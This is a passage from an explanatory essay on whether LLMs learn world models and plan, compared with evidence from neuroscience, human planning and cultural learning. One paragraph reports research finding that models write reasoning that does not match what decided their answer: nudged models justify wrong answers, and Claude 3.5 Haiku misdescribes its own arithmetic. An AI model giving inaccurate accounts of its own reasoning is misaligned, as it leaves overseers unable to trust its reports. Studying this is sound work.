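where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law, it should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

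But the network may have learned a different law. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse. The geometric rules that Johannes Kepler published before Newton was born are enough to predict an ellipse, so training did not require the network to represent force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this reading. In its experiments, transformers given a long stretch of past positions learned a Keplerian model, whereas those given only a short stretch, and built with some simple assumptions about space and time, learned a Newtonian one.

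The difference matters when someone acts. An astronaut can use an ellipse to predict where her ship will coast, but she needs to know the forces to predict what happens if she fires the engine. For orbits, the transformer meets Sutton's demand for a system that predicts what will happen, but it would be little use for planning a spaceflight. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several kinds of system, from video generators to simulators, so a network can have a world model in one sense but not another.

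Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. Networks trained on records of games almost always predicted legal moves. When the team trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were often exactly those on the real one. The network had kept the information needed to predict the next move. That information was still useful for other purposes. A pretrained transformer learned to identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without pretraining.

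They also gave three LLMs, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor, although their training text surely contained Newton's law many times. But the prompt did not say that the ten values were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so the result is weak evidence even about those models.

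### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach many different goals, its policy must contain a predictive model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities that govern the results of actions never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of reaching any goal in the set must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ = 0.1 means that it does at least 90% as well as an ideal agent. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. Someone who can only watch which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate P with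 an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.37 for goals of 5 steps, 0.11 for 50 steps and 0.03 for 500.

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and seeing which one it pursues. Similarly, one could learn how likely a gambler thinks a bent coin is to land heads by offering her a choice of bets. If she would rather bet on more than 60 heads in 100 tosses than on 60 or fewer, but would rather bet on 70 or fewer than on more than 70, she must think the coin lands heads between 60% and 70% of the time.

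This doesn't work for an agent whose goals all concern the very next step, because its best policy can be the same whatever the probabilities are. The theorem is about the goals an agent can reach, however it learned to reach them, so training on one token at a time doesn't automatically make an LLM such an agent. The theorem is therefore a good reply to Sutton's claim that a system that mimics people has no world model. If an imitator reliably reached a wide range of goals that take many steps, its policy would have to contain a world model.

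Whether LLMs are reliable enough for this is a separate question. The theorem's assumptions are far from real-world conditions, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes act at random. The guarantee also depends on competence across a whole set of goals. However, in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed some goals completely.

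Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the assumptions. An outsider could work out from it how the environment behaves, even though using the table involves no planning.

### Three places where planning can happen

An LLM system can plan within a single pass through the network, in its chain of thought, or with outside software that searches through possible actions.

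| Where | What predicts the consequences | What compares the alternatives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the network | Internal activity | Unclear | A fixed number of layers for each token |
| Chain of thought | Predictions the model writes down | Judgements the model writes down | The written reasons may not be what decides the action |
| Outside search | A simulator, fixed rules or the LLM | The search program | Somebody must supply the program and a way to score results |

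The network uses the same layers for every token, whether it is "the" or the first move in a hard puzzle. Maar and colleagues quote critics who argue that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Constant time per token does rule out following ever longer sequences of moves in one pass, but it doesn't rule out the short look-ahead that rhyming requires.

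The evidence that models compare alternatives in this way is weak. Sion tested models in small worlds described in text, looking in their internal activity for signs of the path they did not choose. In the first test, a method that used this activity identified the unchosen path less often than one that used only the text and the model's choice. A later version removed clues that could reveal the answer by elimination, and accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion notes that the method may have been too weak to detect signs that were present.

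A chain of thought allows much more planning than a single pass does, because every token brings another pass through the network and the text remains available for later steps. The model can write down an option, predict what would follow, reject it and try another. This is model-based planning if the written comparison determines what the model does. Look-ahead within a pass still helps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) explains that a model that looks further ahead can pick the right next step directly, while one with less look-ahead starts down a wrong path and uses tokens to backtrack.

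But the reasoning a model writes is not always the reasoning it used. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler case in arithmetic. To work out 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a method it had not learned from people. It estimated the sum on one internal path, found the last digit on another and combined the two. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it gave an explanation it had learned from people, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

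Search run by a program outside the LLM fits the definition of model-based planning best. The program keeps track of possible sequences of actions, a simulator or the LLM predicts where each one leads, and the program picks the best. AlphaZero also combines a network with look-ahead code that people wrote, so if we call AlphaZero a planner, we can say that the LLM and the search program together plan, even if the LLM alone does not.

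A language model can also write out a search in its chain of thought instead of relying on an outside program. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) cites work that teaches models to do this by training them on the recorded steps of search algorithms. These models learn to search by imitation, though they imitate a program rather than a person.

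## Do human brains run on reinforcement learning and planning?

Byrnes's contrast depends on claims about both people and LLMs. If brains run on reinforcement learning, they should contain something like the error signal δ from the chess example, which measures how much better or worse things went than the learner expected. If brains also plan, people should make choices that past reward alone can't explain. Neuroscientists have found evidence for both, though they disagree about the algorithm behind the error signal.

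### A light that comes to predict juice

Neuroscientists call δ the reward prediction error, and they usually write it with one more symbol than the chess version had:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a monkey sees a light and, a moment later, gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let the monkey correct its estimate by half of each error. The light comes on without warning, so the value of the moment before it stays at about 0.

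On the first trial, the monkey has not yet learned that the light predicts juice, so the juice produces a prediction error of δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the error from the juice falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Trial | Value of the light | δ at the light | δ at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
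| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.79 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. These neurons are in the midbrain and release dopamine in areas involved in motivation and action. Before training, most of them fired a short burst when the monkey got juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their activity dropped below normal at exactly the moment the juice was due.

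The formula also explains an older puzzle called blocking. A rat learns that a light means food. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so δ is 0 when the food arrives and there is no error to learn from.

Animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food, which suggests that dopamine matters for learning and does not merely accompany it. Together with the recordings, this made a strong case that brains use something like temporal difference learning, which Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto had brought into psychology in the early 1980s.

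### The dispute over dopamine

Other algorithms could produce the same pattern. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed one called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), which works backwards from the reward. In this model, an animal that gets a reward checks its memory for cues that came before rewards more often than chance, and dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

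They ran eleven tests in mice where the two theories predict different results, and the results fitted ANCCR every time. In the simplest test, mice with no experience of experiments got drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead it grew in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the start. In another test, one cue was followed by a second cue and then by sugar, and the team suppressed dopamine from the start of the second cue until the sugar arrived. The standard model predicted that the mice would not learn to expect the sugar, but all of them did.

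Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only the usual versions of temporal difference learning. The theory does not specify how an animal divides its experience into situations, and its predictions depend on that division. The neuroscientist Joe Paton said in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* that temporal difference learning could explain most of their data with suitable adjustments. Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the ANCCR group, replied that no single version explains all the known results, and warned that a theory this flexible "could literally fit everything".

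The older theory gained ground with *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught mice that a smell led to water 75% of the time. They then gave two groups the same amount of extra water, without warning in the first group and after a different smell in the second. Licking and the dopamine response to the original smell both fell in the first group. In the second, licking did not change and dopamine fell much less. The original smell preceded half of all the water in both groups, so a measure based only on how often the smell came before water can't distinguish them.

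Temporal difference learning can explain the fall in the first group if it also assigns a value to the time between trials. Extra water delivered without warning raises the value of waiting. In the juice example, if the value of waiting rose from 0 to 0.4, the error at the light would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. But the details matter, as Namboodiri would point out, because a version of the theory in which the mouse keeps perfect time wrongly predicts the same fall in both groups.

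In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), who support ANCCR, gave mice a tone followed by sugar water about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn the connection and the second needed nine, so both took about the same total time. ANCCR predicts this relationship, but standard temporal difference models don't, because they leave the speed of learning for the researcher to set.

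In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues tested how animals forget. When a cue stops leading to sugar, mice stop responding to it, but they relearn the connection within a few trials once sugar follows the cue again. Under ANCCR, the old memory should fade only when the mouse gets sugar without that cue before it. Mice that got sugar this way did relearn slowly, even when they got it more than two days after they had stopped responding to the cue.

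In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that could compute the error. They used light to activate certain neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine. This made dopamine neurons fire a burst and then go quiet. The delayed quiet phase in effect subtracts the signal from a moment ago from the present one, which is roughly what V(s′) − V(s) requires. The same response appeared in untrained mice, so the circuit does not depend on learning. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Namboodiri said that this does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares the present with the recent past. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory ran the study, said that temporal difference learning is only part of how brains learn from reward.

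Dopamine neurons also vary more than the 1997 recordings suggested, and some respond to movement, threats or novelty. Even so, both sides accept that animals learn what leads to reward and that dopamine helps them do it. This is enough to support the general claim that brains learn from reward, but not the claim that they use Sutton's algorithm. If ANCCR is right, dopamine helps an animal build a map of causes, which is closer to learning a world model than to learning which actions lead to reward.

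### Choosing again after an unusual result

An animal can learn from reward without planning. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task to distinguish this kind of learning from planning in people. A participant first chooses between two symbols, called left and right here. Left usually leads to picture pair A and occasionally to pair B, while right does the opposite. She then picks one of the two pictures and may win money. Each picture's chance of paying out changes slowly, so she has to keep learning.

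Suppose she chooses left, unexpectedly ends up at pair B, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because that choice was followed by a win. A model-based learner concludes that B is good and switches to right, which usually leads to B.

| First choice led to | Result | A model-free learner tends to | A model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual pair | Money | Repeat the choice | Repeat the choice |
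| The usual pair | No money | Switch | Switch |
| The unusual pair | Money | Repeat the choice | Switch |
| The unusual pair | No money | Switch | Repeat the choice |

Suppose left leads to pair A 70% of the time and to pair B otherwise, while right does the reverse. She thinks the best picture in A wins 40% of the time and the best in B wins 70%. A planner calculates that left would win with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, and right with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61.

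Daw and colleagues found that people were more likely to repeat a choice that had been rewarded, as a model-free learner would, but also took into account whether the result had come about through a common or a rare sequence of events, as a planner would. Many researchers concluded that the brain switches between a fast system that repeats what worked and a slow one that plans.

Later work challenged both halves of this conclusion. According to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), some researchers argue that sophisticated model-free learning can look like planning, and others that planning with a wrong model can look model-free. For example, a participant may wrongly believe that the first symbol affects her luck directly. If she wins after choosing left, she will choose left again however she reached the picture, and her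 choice will look model-free even though she planned it.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare tested this explanation in 2020 by giving people better instructions. In one version, participants travelled by magic carpet, and the story explained unusual results by saying that the wind sometimes blew the carpet to the wrong mountain. People given these instructions behaved almost entirely like model-based learners. Much of the supposed model-free behaviour in earlier studies may therefore have come from confusion about the task.

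This is good evidence that adults can plan two steps ahead when they understand the situation. It doesn't show that they usually do so in daily life, where people repeat some actions thousands of times and have much more opportunity to form habits. The experimenters also explained most of the world model in words, so the participants didn't have to discover it.

### How far ahead do people look?

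Two steps is a very short plan. With K options at each of N steps, there are Kᴺ possible sequences, so ten choices among three options give 59,049. People can't examine them all, so they must have some way to decide which are worth considering.

In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied human planning with a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The rules are simple, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. They built a program to imitate human play and fitted it to each player's moves. The program scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three in a row with a space beside them. It then looks ahead along the most promising line, considers the opponent's best reply, updates its scores and repeats the process. It drops weak moves early and sometimes overlooks a pattern at random, as an inattentive player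 would.

The programs that best matched the stronger players searched deeper and overlooked fewer patterns. Nobody observed the players' plans directly, so their search depth is inferred from their moves. A player who recognizes patterns better might make some of the same moves with less search.

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether chess skill comes from search or pattern recognition. When Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud, he found no difference in how strong and weaker players searched, but the strong ones were much better at remembering positions, which suggested that chess skill was pattern recognition. In later experiments, time pressure and counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts also rely on search. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a proposed compromise, in which better search turns a novice into an expert and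 better pattern recognition turns an expert into a grandmaster. They also report an analysis of more than twelve million online games, in which players spent more time on positions where looking ahead helped most, and the strongest players did this more than others.

The mixture resembles AlphaZero, which looks ahead for a while and then relies on its value function. Some researchers have proposed that people do the same, and call this "plan-until-habit". A person imagines the first few steps and uses past experience to judge the rest.

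Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, represents places further along the routes it could take, as if the rat were imagining each one. This activity is closely related to where the rat goes next. Sion looked for similar signs of rejected paths in language models and found very little. In people, researchers have detected fast sequences of imagined states, with the states 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, and slower sequences at about 800 milliseconds per state. Kuperwajs and colleagues think the slower kind is closer to what planning feels like, but nobody yet knows whether the two serve different purposes.

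People plan, and better players of at least one game seem to plan further ahead. But no step-by-step theory yet accurately explains how a person chooses a chess move, let alone how a scientist chooses a research project.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the whole brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, a theory that an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains sympathetically. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. At birth it can do almost nothing useful, like a neural network with random weights. It gradually learns a world model, proposes plans and predicts how they will turn out. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution specified most of its wiring, and it supplies the rewards, the innate reflexes and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

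How could fixed circuits reward things our ancestors never encountered? A researcher who makes a mistake in front of a famous scientist feels ashamed, but her genes can't contain a circuit for recognising famous scientists. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as a signal to cry, laugh or run away. If certain thoughts have tended to come just before a signal, the predictor will respond to similar thoughts in future. A learned idea such as "she thinks I'm a fool" can therefore trigger an ancient reaction that the steering subsystem would otherwise produce only in simpler situations.

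Asterisk's essay gives some evidence for Byrnes's theory. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found an unusually large share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if the steering circuits contain many specialised instincts and the cortex needs only a general learning method. Other teams have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of the brain area where the flies learn associations. But these findings fit many theories in which instincts train a learner, and the essay calls Byrnes's version "far from validated in its details".

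Byrnes calls the result model-based RL, but he uses the term more broadly than most machine-learning papers, where it usually refers to a program that uses its world model to simulate the future one step at a time. He doesn't think evolution built this procedure into the brain, though people can learn it as a strategy. By his definition, a person who thinks about going to the dentist, feels reluctant and decides to stay home has used model-based RL, even if she never imagined the journey.

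This broader view has some support. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a method in which the learner stores how often each situation tends to lead to every later one, and combines this with what she currently wants. The method can adapt when rewards change, and it takes much less computation than imagining every step. They see this method as one end of a range, with step-by-step simulation at the other and coarser kinds of planning in between. But almost any sensible behaviour fits such a broad definition, so experiments such as the two-step task can't do much to confirm or refute the view.

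Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists also disagree about whether to call the brain's learning RL, and thinks much of the disagreement is about how broadly to use the term. If "RL" only means that actions with good results become more common, hardly anybody would object.

| Claim | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| Animals learn from reward, and dopamine contributes to this | Well established |
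| Dopamine signals temporal difference errors | Strong evidence, but still in dispute |
| People can choose actions by predicting their consequences | Well established for short plans |
| Innate circuits supply many kinds of drive, including social ones | Good evidence, mostly from animals |
| The cortex learns nearly all its content from scratch | A popular hypothesis with indirect support |
| Thought Assessors connect learned ideas to innate drives | Byrnes's hypothesis, largely untested |
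| This design is what lets humans invent sciences | Byrnes's inference, with no direct test |

### Counting bits in a brain

Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their ability from imitation partly because RLVR supplies so few bits. The same argument seems to cause trouble for his account of brains. Suppose a person's senses give her 1,000 bits a second that she couldn't have predicted, and reward gives her one bit a second. Reward then supplies only about 0.1% of the total. These figures are invented, but the sensory figure is modest for a pair of eyes and the reward figure is probably generous.

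The signals that train Thought Assessors might add many bits of training information, but most of them train predictions and are not rewards. If a system's power comes from the source of most of its training bits, then brains get their power from predicting their senses, and reinforcement learning contributes very little.

Byrnes accepts that brains learn a great deal by prediction. But he argues that prediction shapes what a person believes, while reward shapes what she wants and therefore what she does. Someone can know a city's streets perfectly without knowing where she wants to go. In an unfamiliar situation, he argues, learning by prediction doesn't constrain which action a person chooses. He counts thinking as a kind of action, so reward also affects which ideas a mathematician pursues and when she gives up on one.

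Edward Tolman's experiments with rats support the distinction. Rats that explored a maze freely learned its layout before they had any reason to use it, and could later use it to find an efficient route to a goal.

So Byrnes can consistently say that LLMs run on imitation and brains on RL, but he has to base the comparison on how learning turns into behaviour rather than on the number of bits. For LLMs, the number of bits is still evidence, because pretraining directly trains the model to produce the text it predicts. For brains, a few bits from reward could have a large effect by determining how a person uses everything else she knows, much as Millidge argued that a few bits of RL can have a large effect on a pretrained model.

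RL powers human intelligence only in a limited sense, because it is a reasonable explanation of why people do things but a poor one of where most of their knowledge comes from. A chess player who knew everything about the game but wanted nothing would not move a piece. If she wanted to win but couldn't predict what her moves would lead to, she would lose. Reward explains why she makes a plan, but much of the plan's quality comes from a world model that she learned mostly by prediction.

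The line between beliefs and desires is also less clear in the brain than in Byrnes's summary. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned to connect earlier cues with what came next, even when neither event was rewarding, but they did not come to value those cues, as they should have if dopamine simply added value. Dopamine therefore seems to help train the world model too. Reward also affects beliefs by influencing what people choose to learn. A person who enjoys chemistry reads more of it and learns to predict more of what happens in a laboratory.

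An LLM after RLVR is more like this picture of a brain than the simple contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning suggests, because reward has trained it to use what it learned by prediction. The main difference is that an LLM has a large repertoire of human behaviour before it receives any reward, whereas on Byrnes's account a baby starts with only a few reflexes and must acquire everything else by trying things she wants to do, including copying other people.

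## How much of human ability comes from copying other people?

Babies grow up among people who already know how to talk, cook and count. Anthropologists who study cultural evolution have argued in detail that adults got most of their abilities from such people. If they are right, human ability also depends heavily on imitation, and Byrnes's contrast between people and LLMs looks weaker.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

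Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. To eat, she would have to hunt seals through the ice. The Central Inuit, who lived there, sniffed a breathing hole to check that a seal still used it, felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it with snow and hung a bit of down over the gap. Then they waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. She would also need to make a harpoon, waterproof boots, a snow house, and a lamp that burns seal fat. Boyd and his co-authors argue that no individual is clever enough to work all this out. People manage it through social learning, or learning from others, and each generation adds small improvements to what it inherits.

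They oppose a view close to Byrnes's account of human ability. The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker hold that people thrive because they reason about cause and effect, using mental models of the world to invent tools as they need them. They think social learning mainly makes those inventions easier to spread.

Two Arctic expeditions provide a rough test of how much people depend on copying others. In the 1840s, ice trapped the British explorer John Franklin's two ships at King William Island. The crews had about two years to learn how to live there, but all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the local Inuit how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. Franklin's men are not a fair test of human ingenuity, however, because they had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning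 from their tinned food.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed this isolated group's older members, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools, and the population shrank without them, but nobody managed to reinvent them in the about forty years before visitors from Baffin Island brought them back. The Polar Inuit then adopted them immediately.

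Learning from reward can even lead people to the wrong behavior. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook is safer copying her elders than learning only from results, because skipping a step would save work and make no difference she could notice.

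Still, there would be nothing worth copying if nobody ever changed anything. Boyd and colleagues describe how hunters in West Greenland began shooting from kayaks, which veered off course while the hunters took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried to fix this by trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of European rudders, but that didn't work very well either. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but they were embarrassed by their crude rudders and hid them below the waterline, where the rudders turned out to work. Reimer experimented with a goal in mind, as Byrnes would expect, but the crucial improvement happened by accident when others copied him.

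### Copying steps that do nothing

Children copy even when they could do better by thinking. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed this with a puzzle box. A demonstrator pushed a tool into a hole in the top, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward. The hole in the top led only to a barrier. One box was opaque, and the other was identical but clear, so anyone looking at the clear one could see that the first step did nothing.

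Twelve young chimpanzees tried both boxes, half of them starting with the opaque one. The table gives the median share of their tool insertions that went into the useless hole:

| First box | With the opaque box | With the clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 59% | 6% |
| Clear | 8% | 0% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, then mostly dropped it once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box ignored the step from the beginning. Sixteen children aged three and four copied the useless step with both boxes, a behavior psychologists call over-imitation.

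The children may have wanted to please the experimenter. In a pilot study, some told her that they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study she left the room while they played. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box using some useless steps. Most children, and even most adults, copied every useless step, although nobody had taught them or asked them to copy.

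Copying steps that seem unnecessary is a sensible habit when preparing a food like manioc, even though it looks foolish with a clear box. Anyone who skipped such steps with manioc, as the chimpanzees did with the box, could slowly be poisoned.

### When does copying pay?

Copying saves effort, but that alone does not help a population. Suppose the right way to hunt brings a benefit of 10 and working it out takes effort equal to 3, so an independent learner ends up with 7. A copier avoids that effort. While copiers are rare, most of them copy somebody who has recently worked it out, so they might be right 90% of the time and average 9. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and their knowledge gets out of date as conditions change. When copiers are right only 70% of the time, they also average 7, and copying has no further advantage. The whole population then averages 7, the same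 as if nobody copied.

Boyd and colleagues see three ways out of this trap. People can save copying for problems that are too hard to solve on their own, they can improve slightly on what they copy, and they can choose successful people to copy. Copying successful people can produce new designs without much understanding. If a hunter copies the shape of one good bow and the sinew lashing of another, her bow may be better than both.

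*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell 2010) describes a computer tournament that tested what kind of learner does best. Entrants competed for €10,000 by submitting strategies for simulated agents. The agents could perform 100 behaviours, a few with high payoffs and most with low ones, and the payoffs occasionally changed. In each round, an agent could try out a random new behaviour, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only when they used a behaviour they knew, and those with higher average payoffs had more offspring.

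The best of the 104 entries, called discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing, although the organisers had expected mixed strategies to win. When the organisers reprogrammed it to learn only by trying things out, it came last among the ten finalists. Copying won even though 53% of observations in the first stage taught the observer no new behaviour and trying something out took no more time than observing.

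It won because agents usually perform the best behaviour they know, so a copier sees only what others have already selected. The payoffs followed an exponential distribution, for which the best of n behaviours has an expected payoff of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the average. Copying an agent that performs the best of the three behaviours it knows is therefore worth 1.83 times as much, on average, as trying a random new one. LLMs get some of the same benefit from human writing, because people are more likely to publish a proof that works than one that doesn't.

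However, populations made up only of copiers did poorly unless copying errors kept introducing new behaviours. The winning strategy, discountmachine, could win without such errors only because agents using other strategies introduced new behaviours. Copying can therefore be the best way for an individual to learn even if it works poorly as a society's only source of knowledge.

In a later tournament, behaviours could also be improved gradually. Its report, *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, concludes that blind copying is favoured even more when behaviours are complex products of collective improvement.

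According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than would benefit them. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, 68 of 225 participants never copied anyone, and only 19 copied on more than half of the 100 questions. Yet among participants who could see how successful others were, those who copied more scored better. If people copy mainly when they can't solve a problem themselves, we should expect them to copy less in a quiz, where guessing is easy and safe, than when learning to survive in the Arctic.

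### A better wheel without a better theory

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of twelve positions, allowing 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is at the start.

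Students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Every student after the first began by seeing the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which of two wheels would win in each of ten races. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, so the later students made faster wheels without understanding them better.

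In 14 other chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories covered one of the two factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about the distance of the weights from the axle learned more about that factor and less about the centre of mass, partly because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

The anthropologist Olivier Morin praised the experiment but objected to a conclusion some people might draw from it. He pointed out that the students had some understanding, though imperfect, and did not tinker at random. They avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects. They also saw how fast each wheel went, so every student in the chain was using trial and error with a score. The experiment shows that copying can preserve the results of many people's trial and error, but not that it can replace trial and error.

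### What Patel and Sutton disagreed about

In an interview with Sutton, Patel said that children begin by imitating, for example by trying to make their mother's sounds, and later copy the skills of the adults around them. Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. A baby may want to make the same sound as her mother, he said, but she gets no examples of the actions that would produce it.

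Patel asked whether school counted as training data. Sutton called formal schooling an exception that nobody should base a theory on, and said that squirrels learn all about the world without it. Patel then cited Henrich's work on seal hunting to argue that nobody can reason through so many steps, so a young hunter must start by imitating her elders. Sutton said he thought about it "the same way", but that imitation was still a small addition to trial and error and prediction.

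Sutton accepted the anthropological account of copying but thought it less important than Patel did. He wants to explain what people share with other animals, while Patel wants to explain how people got to the moon. Copying, which Sutton called a "small thing", is most of the answer to Patel's question, since squirrels also learn by trial and error and that alone hasn't given them similar abilities.

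Sutton's point about muscles is well supported because, as Byrnes also argues, watching someone speak doesn't supply the commands for moving one's own mouth. But Sutton's claim that animals have no basic learning process called imitation is too confident. Horner and Whiten showed one group of chimpanzees how to lift the door of a box and another how to slide it. The first group used lifting 96% of the time, compared with 33% for the second. The chimpanzees may have combined prediction with trial and error, but what they saw affected their actions as well as their expectations.

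### Copying because one wants to

Byrnes accepts that people copy one another, but denies that they do it the way a pretrained LLM does. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines seeing a man queue and then get ice cream. An observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this doesn't make her want to queue unless she already likes ice cream. Most people also have an innate drive to fit in, so they may join or avoid a queue because of who is in it. Byrnes argues that in both cases, as in his skateboarding example, the motive for copying ultimately comes from reward.

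Several experiments have examined how other people's choices affect the way people learn from rewards. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, had participants choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won points more often. Between their own choices, participants saw what another player chose but not whether that player won. They believed the player was another participant, but in the first two experiments a computer made the choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other.

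The researchers compared three explanations of copying. Seeing a choice might briefly bias the learner's next decision. It might help her work out what the other player values, which she then takes into account. Or it might directly raise the value she herself gives to that symbol, as though choosing it had earned her a reward:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α(1 − Q(d))

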